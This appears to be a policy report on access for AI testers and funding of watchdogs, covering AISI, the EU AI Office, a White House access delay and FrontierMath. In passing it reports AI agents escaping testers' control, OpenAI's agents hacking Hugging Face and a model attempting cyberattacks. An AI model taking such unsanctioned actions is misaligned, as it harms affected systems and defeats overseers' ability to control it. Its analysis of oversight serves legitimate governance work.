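| Testing centre's agreements (US) | New models from five developers, before and after release | Yes |
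| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Up to 30 days with models above a secret threshold for cyber ability | Yes |
| AISI (UK) | Whatever developers agree to share | Yes |
| AI Act (EU) | Documents, and access to the model itself | Only by risking a large fine |
| SB 53 (California) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | No, but the law gives no access to models |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports | No, but the law gives no access to models |

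The American testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements covered access to major new models and joint research on how to test them. A developer can choose to stop cooperating.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, added a second voluntary route. He told the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War to develop classified tests of cyber ability, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

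The Federation of American Scientists objects to letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the threshold and apply it. If the director set it too high, a dangerous model would fall below it, the government would never ask for its 30 days, and outsiders couldn't tell, because the tests are secret. The Federation also points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish some.

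The order covers only cyber ability, so it provides no check on a developer's claim about biological weapons. The public also can't read the detailed terms, because the White House finalised its framework for the tests in August but still hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* raises the broader concern that once officials treat AI models as a matter of national security, the usual expectations of debate, disclosure and oversight tend to weaken.

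The EU's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access, including to source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

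A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there is very little evidence of how well they work. The Act doesn't require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and its duties mainly concern models that companies put on the European market. If a developer kept its most dangerous model for its own staff or for American customers, the AI Office would have a much weaker claim to see it.

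California and New York rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. To enforce that ban, the state first has to learn that a statement was false. Once it sues a company, as it has sued OpenAI, it can demand internal documents. These may be more useful for checking claims about conduct than anything the company has to publish.

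### What goodwill has achieved

Britain's AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer by Narayan (2026), then a junior technology minister. Westminster Brief records a minister praising AISI as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic on Mythos. No regulator had built a comparable record by compelling access.

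Cooperation also affects how good a test is. When British and American testers assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, the way its developer hosted it limited which tests they could run. A law can make a company hand over a model, but it is harder to make its engineers point out that a test is using the wrong settings.

A legal right would not necessarily end this help. American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, and federal rules entitle them to the same immediate access as regular plant employees. The inspectors still spend much of their time talking to people who want to help them. The AI Act similarly lets the AI Office start a "structured dialogue" with a developer before making a formal demand. Officials with a legal right can start with a polite request, and the company knows that a formal demand can follow if it refuses.

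Voluntary access also lets companies choose whether to be checked, so the published results may make the industry look better than it is. Officials could treat a refusal as a warning sign, but only if they know that the company refused and why.

### Does a dependent tester go easier on companies?

The best evidence that dependence corrupts auditors comes from Gujarat, where auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited made up readings. That evidence applies less directly to AISI, which depends on developers only for access to models and pays its evaluators whether or not a developer likes their report.

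AISI reported weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, and developers kept working with it. This is only weak evidence against the fear that testers soften their findings to stay on good terms with developers, because the *Frontier AI Trends Report* didn't compare individual developers. The British and American testers did name Kimi K3 when they found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. They may have had a good reason to treat it differently, since it was about to become free to download. But we would also expect them to treat it differently if they needed to stay on good terms with American developers and had less to lose from offending a Chinese one.

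A legal right of access wouldn't necessarily fix this. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American proposal from November 2026, would place independent examiners inside AI companies. It is modeled partly on federal oversight of large financial institutions, as well as on oversight of nuclear plants and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. Bank examiners already had extensive legal access before the 2008 financial crisis, but in a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

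Working alongside a company every day can make examiners lenient, even if the company can't deny them access. A legal right of access removes one reason for leniency, the fear of losing access, but leaves others, including the prospect of a job at the company.

### The White House asks for a delay

AISI's voluntary access failed in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give the institute its new Mythos 5.1 model. The company announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Neither side of this argument had given much weight to a restriction of this kind.

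On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico revealed that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives the administration's reasons for the review. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

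The security argument has some force, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws could do a lot of damage if stolen from a tester, and AISI had admitted in August that it lost control of agents in its own tests. But delaying the tests also delays finding problems that a second team might catch. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends that security concerns not hinder safety-critical evaluation.

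Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request. The company declined to comment, but it had good reason to avoid another fight with the administration, since the Pentagon had already labelled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI also declined to comment, and it is not publicly known whether it withheld anything. AISI was running simulations with GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, in late September, but OpenAI could have supplied it before the White House intervened.

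Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna were already on the market, so AISI could presumably have bought ordinary access to them. That would have let it rerun a capability test, but not look for dangers before release or switch off the safeguards.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) explains that developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

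Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access was restored, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI's loss of access to Anthropic's new models probably lasted longer, because the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared.

### Would a British law have helped?

There is no sign that either company was punishing AISI for a harsh report, so the episode is weak evidence on whether testers soften their findings when they depend on developers for access. But it shows that a tester can lose access without having upset a developer. It also made refusals harder to interpret, because an official who knew only that AISI hadn't tested Mythos 5.1 could not have told whether Anthropic was hiding a problem or doing what the White House had asked.

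In July the House of Commons science committee cited American restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. That same month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the US administration as dictating which companies could use new models.

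A British right of access might have strengthened the companies' position with the White House, because they could have said they had a legal duty to let AISI test anything they sold in Britain. But Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a duty tied to British sales wouldn't have covered it. If Washington had insisted on the delay for the other models, the companies could have postponed their British launches, leaving both AISI and British customers waiting for the models.

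Supporters of voluntary access can also point out that diplomacy fixed the problem in weeks, while a bill would have taken much longer. I think this is a fair point about speed, but AISI's renewed access depends on permission from a foreign government, which could withdraw it when the next model appears.

### Parliament asks for powers

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the question on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described leaving over safety concerns, and MPs then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on topics including their work with AISI. The hearing opened a long-term inquiry, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

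The inquiry's first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of independent verification of safety claims. The MPs praise AISI and say voluntary cooperation has made its work possible. They want to protect that cooperation, but warn that it doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

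Even if AISI got every model it asked for and concluded that one was too dangerous to release, it could tell the company and the minister, but the company could release the model anyway. The committee therefore lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap. It also acknowledges that any British law would have limited reach, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction.

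The government has not committed to a right of access. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. On 23 September Narayan (2026), by then minister for AI, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

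In evidence to MPs on 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for an international agreement that he hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks, and he suggested that the experts might work inside the companies. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

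But Burnham did not announce a power to make companies accept those experts. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

Burnham based much of this on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

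They also warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The article also attributes to the letter the claim that AI able to improve itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript Burnham says this in his own words after he has finished quoting.

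The institute gave this blunt warning even though it depends on developers' goodwill. But it was criticising the whole field's methods, which is much safer than telling a minister that one company's claim was false. Some people at the companies agree with the criticism. Burnham told MPs that his conversations with leading developers, including Anthropic, suggested that even they were becoming worried.

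If the letter is right, the most important claims may soon be about how companies use AI internally, and early access to a finished model won't be enough to check them. A tester would need records of which research the AI did, how much it sped up the work, and who supervised it. METR saw some of this information at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When Byrne raised those redactions with Burnham, he described the companies' concerns but didn't say whether he would require them to disclose more.

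### Researchers with an ordinary account

Independent researchers have much less access than AISI. They mostly use the same accounts as everyone else, under terms of service that often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. This makes safeguard claims harder to check, since the obvious way to test a safeguard is to try to break it. A company can close the account of a researcher who tries, and possibly sue.

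This has happened to people with a reasonable purpose. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could produce images very close to stills from well-known films. He opened new accounts to continue testing, and Midjourney banned those too.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for researchers who test a company's models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing, since a suspension could stop them from finishing the work even if they were safe from a lawsuit.

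Companies reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting independent organisations, such as universities, vet applicants, so that a developer can't just choose researchers who are friendly to it. A company could also let suspended researchers appeal. Some developers already promise not to sue certain security researchers, but a company can change its policy, so a statute would offer firmer protection.

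In 2024 researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks, to protect research on the trustworthiness of AI. The office recommended against it, largely because it thought the obstacles to this research came from other sources, such as the companies' terms of service, which an exemption would have left in place.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving outside researchers a right of access. It lets vetted researchers obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. The AI Act gives researchers no equivalent right to examine a frontier model, although the Commission can appoint some of them as experts for its own evaluations.

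Safe harbour would mainly help people test released models. It wouldn't give them access to unreleased models, versions without safeguards, or the logs needed to work out how often a safeguard fails. But it would be cheap and would let far more people look for false safeguard claims than any government could employ.

### Comparing Brussels with London

The EU's new powers make it possible to test some of this. AISI and the AI Office deal with many of the same developers, but AISI relies on goodwill while the AI Office can threaten fines. For each major release, both could record when they asked for access, when they got it, whether the safeguards were off, and which documents the company supplied. If developers consistently gave AISI more, and sooner, that would support the case for voluntary access. If the AI Office got just as much without long legal disputes, the fear that legal powers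 make developers less cooperative would look exaggerated.

The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because AISI has three years of relationships with companies and more experience running these tests. If a company that had been open with the AI Office before August 2026 later sent it only what the law required, that would be better evidence that relations had soured than a difference between the access companies give AISI and the AI Office.

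Softening is harder to detect from outside. Parliament could appoint someone with security clearance to compare AISI's internal findings with what it published. If AISI withheld serious findings about companies that give it early access more often than equally serious findings about models anyone can download, its critics would have a strong case. The reviewer would need to allow for findings that AISI kept secret because publishing them would help attackers.

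AISI could publish a list of every model it asked to test before release, with the company's answer and any reason it gave. AISI wouldn't need new powers to do this, although developers might dislike it and the White House might object. If a model was missing from AISI's results, the public could at least see whether AISI had asked to test it and who had refused.

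## Who can fund watchdogs without steering their findings?

A watchdog with access to a model still needs money for staff and computing, and whoever supplies it may influence what the watchdog finds. A funder can do this by choosing which groups to support and which questions to pay for, without demanding changes to a report. A group that hopes for another grant may also avoid a subject without being asked to.

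Watchdogs also face much richer opponents. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. Watchdogs could get the money to counter this lobbying from six main sources.

| Source | Who decides | How the money flows | What it can't pay for | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
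| Government grants | Ministers or agencies | Grants and contracts from public budgets | Work outside the grant's purpose | Budget cut, or no renewal |
| Charges on developers | Legislature sets the charge, fund's managers spend it | Compulsory payments to a fund or regulator | Anything the law leaves out | Change in the law |
| Intervenor compensation | Regulator, usually after a case | Company in the case repays a group's costs | Work outside formal cases | Rejected claim, or no cases |
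| Ratepayer-funded advocate office | Governor or legislature | Charges that customers pay through their bills | Issues outside its industry | Budget cut, or a new director |
| Foundations and wealthy donors | Donors and their staff | Grants and gifts | Subjects the donors don't care about | No renewal |
| Developers' gifts, credits or fees | The company | Contracts, cash or free use of models | Anything the company refuses | Company's decision |

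### Public money

Government grants make a watchdog less dependent on developers but more dependent on officials it may need to criticise. METR says it receives funding from AISI and earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. If METR decided that AISI's own tests were poor, saying so would mean criticising a funder.

A ratepayer advocate office gets steadier money because utility customers pay for it through their bills. These offices have measurably lowered utilities' profits. California's office had 137 authorised posts and took part in 176 cases in 2012, according to the California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013). But the governor appoints its director and can dismiss them at any time, so secure funding doesn't do much to protect its independence.

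Few people pay a regulated monopoly for AI, so an AI advocate couldn't rely on a surcharge of this kind. A legislature would have to charge developers, who could then raise their prices.

### How California pays intervenors

A state can also pay outside groups to argue the public's case. Under intervenor compensation, a regulator orders payment of a group's costs if the group contributes to a decision. Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Participation*, count 13 American states with active programmes for utility cases. The largest is California's, which the state's utilities commission started in 1981.

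To qualify, a group must represent customers and show "significant financial hardship". Under the statute, reproduced by Public.Law, a group can show hardship if each member has little at stake compared with the cost of taking part. Most consumer groups could do this easily, since no household would spend $300,000 on lawyers and experts to save $40 a year.

The group must also make a "substantial contribution", which the statute defines as presenting a factual claim, legal argument or recommendation that the commission adopts at least in part. The commission has sometimes been more generous. The auditor describes a case in which the commission rejected a group's argument but still counted the work, because the group's unusual point of view had improved the commission's deliberations.

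AT&T withdrew its proposed takeover of T-Mobile before the commission reached a final decision, then challenged the payments to groups that had taken part. In 2016, an appeals court ruled that groups could still claim payment, but only for work that had contributed to specific orders or rulings.

A group normally has to announce that it intends to claim compensation within 30 days of the first conference in the case. It then has 60 days after the decision to submit its claim and timesheets. One of the commission's judges decides what the group contributed, and the commission can cut hours that were excessive or duplicated someone else's work. According to the CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Program*, hourly rates depend on a person's role as a lawyer, expert or advocate and their experience. The commission based the rates on a study of market pay, and they took effect in 2021.

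An award from May 2026 shows how useful this can be. The utility PG&E had asked to raise its spending limits for connecting customers to the grid by more than $3 billion. It claimed this would raise an average household's rates by 1.8%. The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, objected that the figure left out $295 million in costs the commission had already approved. The commission found that PG&E's evidence didn't support its claim. It also adopted TURN's proposed cut-off date for new projects, which lowered the 2026 limit by $510 million.

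The CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026) gave TURN the full $289,380 it claimed. TURN reported almost 490 hours of work, so the award comes to about $590 an hour, including any expenses. TURN, an outside group, used its legal right to a company's data to show that the evidence didn't support the company's numerical claim, which is very close to what an AI watchdog would do.

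### Slow payments and a few regular winners

California awarded $25.5 million for 337 claims from 2008 to 2012, or about $5 million a year. Ten groups received 84% of the money, and TURN alone got about half. TURN received another $24.8 million between 2020 and early 2024, according to newspaper figures it reposted.

New groups struggle to get started because the money arrives late. State law gives the commission 75 days to decide a claim, but it met that deadline for only 6% of claims in the years the auditor examined. TURN's award in May 2026 took 195 days. The CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) shows that some claims from October 2024 were still undecided in August.

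One organisation told Westbrook and colleagues that it is paid an average of 30 months after a case opens. Some groups borrow at 9% or 10% interest while they wait. A group that borrowed $300,000 for two years at 10% would owe $60,000 in simple interest. The commission pays much less interest than that on overdue awards, so the group could lose money even if it won its case and was paid for every hour it claimed.

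Fees are even more concentrated in a separate California programme for insurance cases. One group, Consumer Watchdog, received 97% of the fees awarded in 2025, or $1.43 million, according to state data reported by Araullo in *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*. The group's founder wrote the law that created the programme. An insurers' trade association, whose members are on the other side of these cases, told PropertyCasualty360 (2026) that the programme rewards delay.

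### What an AI version would need

Intervenor compensation can steer a group even if the company has no control over payment. A 2021 Illinois law paid groups only if the regulator adopted one of their significant recommendations. Westbrook and colleagues found that this encouraged groups to take safe positions instead of raising new issues. Few groups applied, and the state removed the requirement in 2025.

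An AI regulator that paid only for successful arguments would similarly reward watchdogs for predicting what it already believed. It might also pay nothing for useful confirmation. If a group reran a developer's test and got the same result, the regulator might decide that the group had only duplicated the developer's work. Watchdogs would then have a financial reason to look for faults. A better rule would be to pay for competent work that was "useful and seriously considered", whichever side it supported.

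An AI programme would also need formal cases for groups to join, which could include the EU AI Office's decisions on whether a developer is complying with the AI Act, or California's yearly review of which developers its law should cover. Groups would need a right to see test transcripts and other evidence, as TURN could see PG&E's data. Eligibility couldn't depend on being a customer, because a model could harm people who had never used it. The rules should also exclude groups funded by the developer or its competitors.

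California's hourly rates would be high enough to pay technical staff. IFP estimates that an evaluator costs $350,000 a year, which is about $175 an hour over 2,000 hours. Computing is a bigger problem because the bills arrive long before a decision. A single $100,000 run, the cost of Anthropic's attack on HAWK, would use up more than a third of TURN's award.

Michigan's programme would suit this kind of work better. An independent board approves a budget at the start and pays up to 85% of it as the group spends the money. The group gets the rest after the board approves its final report.

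Michigan's board reports that its grants have saved customers many times what they cost. However, it lists $124 million in savings for each of two groups that worked on the same case, so adding up the listed savings would count that money twice.

### Drug companies' fees

Developers could pay fees directly to a regulator instead. American drug companies have done this since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, and their fees now cover about two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating human drugs. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug. Congress must also maintain a minimum level of public funding, so that fees add to it rather than replace it.

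The fees that drug companies pay let the FDA hire more reviewers and approve drugs faster. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with industry over what it will deliver in return, including deadlines such as ten months to review most standard applications. Companies can therefore help decide how long reviewers have to look for problems, although they can't buy an approval.

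In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, though withdrawals are rare, so this estimate was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

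FDA staff disputed the data. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a further analysis, which again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The deadlines may not have caused all of these problems, because reviewers may take longest over the most doubtful drugs, and decisions on those would then tend to come near the deadline anyway.

The studies are also evidence about the effects of deadlines, not of who pays. A taxpayer-funded regulator could have the same problem if politicians set the same deadlines. For AI, fees should therefore be kept separate from promises about speed. If developers paid a testing centre on condition that it finished within 30 days, staff might run tests with a smaller token budget near the end of the month and miss a dangerous ability.

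### Foundations and wealthy donors

AI watchdogs rely mostly on donations. METR's supporters include the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors, as well as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and employees of the trading firm Jane Street. METR's *Why donate?* presents this wide range of donors as a protection for its independence.

METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its earlier policy, which Barnes explained in *Quick takes*, allowed gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. The new rule is a clear improvement, but as worded it doesn't cover former employees, who may still own a lot of shares in the company they left.

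Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, depends much more on one donor. Its *Funders* page lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That total is roughly 96% of the listed donations for which Epoch gives an amount.

Some of these donors also have money in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder along with his wife, Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000 in 2025. Such donors may have more to give when Anthropic does well, and a damaging report about the company could cost them money. There is no public evidence that either has tried to change a finding. They have also put a lot of money into studying AI's dangers, so their views may influence what watchdogs study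 more than their investments do.

Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that the gains will give it more money when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for its budget, but it also means that a group measuring AI progress profits when investors expect more progress.

Watchdogs could avoid relying on a few rich people by raising small donations from the public. In the early 1980s, California tried to raise money for consumer advocates through inserts in utility bills, but the US Supreme Court found that making a utility include them could violate the utility's right to free speech. A law that made chatbots ask users to support AI watchdogs would probably face the same objection.

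### FrontierMath

A company can benefit from funding a watchdog without changing any results. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that Epoch created, and used it to promote its o3 model in December 2024. The model scored 25.2%, while the previous best was 2%.

OpenAI paid for the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was holding back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, which it got only shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score.

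According to The Decoder, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a footnote to the fifth update of its FrontierMath paper. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know who was paying. A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that most of them had expected the problems to stay private and only Epoch to run the test. In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part.

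There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders had no good way to rule it out. The 50 withheld solutions help only a little. If a model scored 25% on those 50 problems, the 95% confidence interval would be about 12 percentage points either way, so only a large gap between that score and its score on the other problems would reveal an unfair advantage.

Epoch kept its freedom to publish, and its contract with OpenAI doesn't seem to have controlled its findings. In April 2025 it tested the released version of OpenAI's o3 and published a score of about 10%, much less flattering than OpenAI's own figure, even though OpenAI had paid it. The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power. The harm came from secrecy and from giving OpenAI the answers.

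Epoch still works for the companies it measures. In 2026 OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data, and Google DeepMind paid for a test of one of its systems on FrontierMath's problems. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners, and it lists these contracts publicly. Readers can now take the relationship into account, which they couldn't in December 2024.

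### Free tokens and a biosecurity lab

A watchdog that refuses money from AI developers may still depend on them for computing. METR discloses that it uses a lot of free tokens from the companies whose models it studies. Replacing those tokens could be expensive. AISI's cyber tests can use nearly 18 billion tokens for one model, which would cost almost $180,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. If a developer withdrew its free tokens, METR could still study the model, but it might have to run fewer or cheaper tests.

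Foundations can reduce this dependence by paying for computing. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for that purpose. At the same assumed price, the grant would pay for about three runs of AISI's cyber tests.

Britain will accept developers' help on a much larger scale. The government has set aside £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI will contribute another £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to relevant models. Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), which relays the Cabinet Office's announcement, notes that none of the companies' contributions are cash.

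The lab could probably do much more research with this help. But the companies set the price of their own credits, so £100 million in credits may cost them far less to provide. The companies may also be able to influence which models the lab uses. This matters more if a minister asks the lab whether OpenAI's latest model could help someone make a weapon than if the lab is developing vaccines. For that kind of safety question, the government should pay for the computing itself.

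### A levy with numbers

Developers could fund watchdogs without choosing them if the payment were compulsory. If a government charged 0.1% of revenue, a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would pay $50 million, five times the $10 million allocated to CAISI. If the developer passed on the full cost, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by two cents.

Split in IFP's proportions between staff, contracts and computing, $50 million would pay for about 110 people and provide $3.4 million for computing. That would be enough for several watchdog groups with different specialities.

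Under a fixed-rate levy, a watchdog's budget falls when the industry has a bad year. Michigan avoids this by fixing the total and dividing it among utilities according to their revenue. If an AI law did the same with a total of $100 million and three developers, each would pay a share based on its revenue, and the total would stay at $100 million even if their combined revenue fell.

| Developer | Revenue | Payment | Revenue after A loses half its sales | New payment |
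|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $50 million | $25 billion | $33.3 million |
| B | $30 billion | $30 million | $30 billion | $40 million |
| C | $20 billion | $20 million | $20 billion | $26.7 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $100 million | $75 billion | $100 million |

With a 0.1% levy, the fund would have shrunk to $75 million. A fixed total keeps it at $100 million, but B and C would have good reason to complain about paying more because a rival did badly. The law would also need to raise the total as the industry grew, or the watchdogs would struggle to keep up with new models.

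A start-up with no revenue would pay nothing under either system, but watchdogs could still investigate it because the shared fund, not the company, would pay for the investigation.

### Who should hold the money

A compulsory levy doesn't protect watchdogs if developers can influence how the money is spent. In Oregon, energy companies and advocacy groups negotiate the funding rules, and the regulator approves the agreement. The current agreement expires in December 2027, so an advocate who has upset the companies may soon have to bargain with them over money.

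Having the regulator fund watchdogs creates a different problem, because watchdogs also need to criticise regulators. In Wisconsin, the utility commissioners decide who gets funded. Advocates there told Westbrook and colleagues that whether environmental groups counted as representing the public had varied with the commissioners' politics.

Michigan comes closest to removing the payer's influence. The state treasury holds the money, and a five-member board awards the grants. Members have experience in consumer advocacy, but can't have recent jobs or financial ties with utilities or belong to a group seeking a grant. The board meets in public and reports to the legislature every year. However, the governor appoints all five members from shortlists, and they serve only two years.

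An AI fund could copy most of this but needs stronger protection from politicians. Legislators would set the levy, the tax authority would collect it, and the treasury would keep it in a separate account. Universities, consumer groups, the courts and other institutions could each nominate board members for staggered six-year terms. The board would award grants for at least three years and publish its reasons. Developers would have no seat or veto, and could see a report early only to check it for trade secrets or dangerous details.

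The board would still need people who could recognise a good evaluation. In a field this small, they would often know the applicants, and might fund friends or people who shared their views about AI. The board could reduce this risk by asking outside experts only whether each applicant was competent, then choosing among those who were by lottery.

An endowment would give watchdogs even more freedom. Indiana set up a trust in 1997 with $3 million from a settlement with a utility, and spends roughly what the trust earns. At a 4% return, an AI endowment would need $1.25 billion to produce $50 million a year. This is a lot to raise at once, though it is 2.5% of one year's revenue for the developer with $50 billion in annual revenue. Indiana's trust is a poor model for how to run an endowment, because each board member represents a party to the original settlement and the board publishes very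 little about its awards.

### Ranking the models

No source does best on independence, stability and scale, and the order below is a judgement rather than a measurement.

| Rank | Model | Independence | Stability | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Levy with an independent board | High from developers, moderate from politicians | High if the law fixes the total | $50 million or more a year |
| 2 | Advocate office | High from companies, lower from the governor | High | 137 posts in California (2012) |
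| 3 | Foundations and donors | Depends on their investments and how many there are | Low to moderate | $22.7 million in Epoch's largest grant |
| 4 | Intervenor compensation | High from companies, lower from the regulator | Low for new groups | About $5 million a year in California (2008 to 2012) |
| 5 | Government grants | High from developers, low from government | Low | Potentially large |
| 6 | Developers' gifts, credits and fees | Low | Low | Up to £200 million in kind for one lab |

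Foundations rank above intervenor compensation mainly because AI regulation has so few formal cases for watchdogs to join. If the EU's AI Office began holding public proceedings on whether developers' safety claims were true, intervenor compensation could quickly become more useful. Government grants would rank higher if a government kept funding a watchdog that had publicly embarrassed it.

The levy's first place is the least certain part of this ranking because the best example, Michigan's fund, awards only about $2 million a year. A $50 million fund would attract far more lobbying. If developers persuaded legislators to cut it after a critical report, or politicians filled its board with allies, several foundations with different interests would be a safer source of money.

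Developers' money ranks low partly because of the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported far more honestly once the plants no longer chose and paid them. Free tokens may not have the same effect as a fee. A levy board could test this by paying for all the computing of a randomly chosen half of its grantees, while the others kept using free tokens from developers. Both halves would examine the same models. If they reported equally serious faults equally often, watchdogs could accept free tokens with much less worry.
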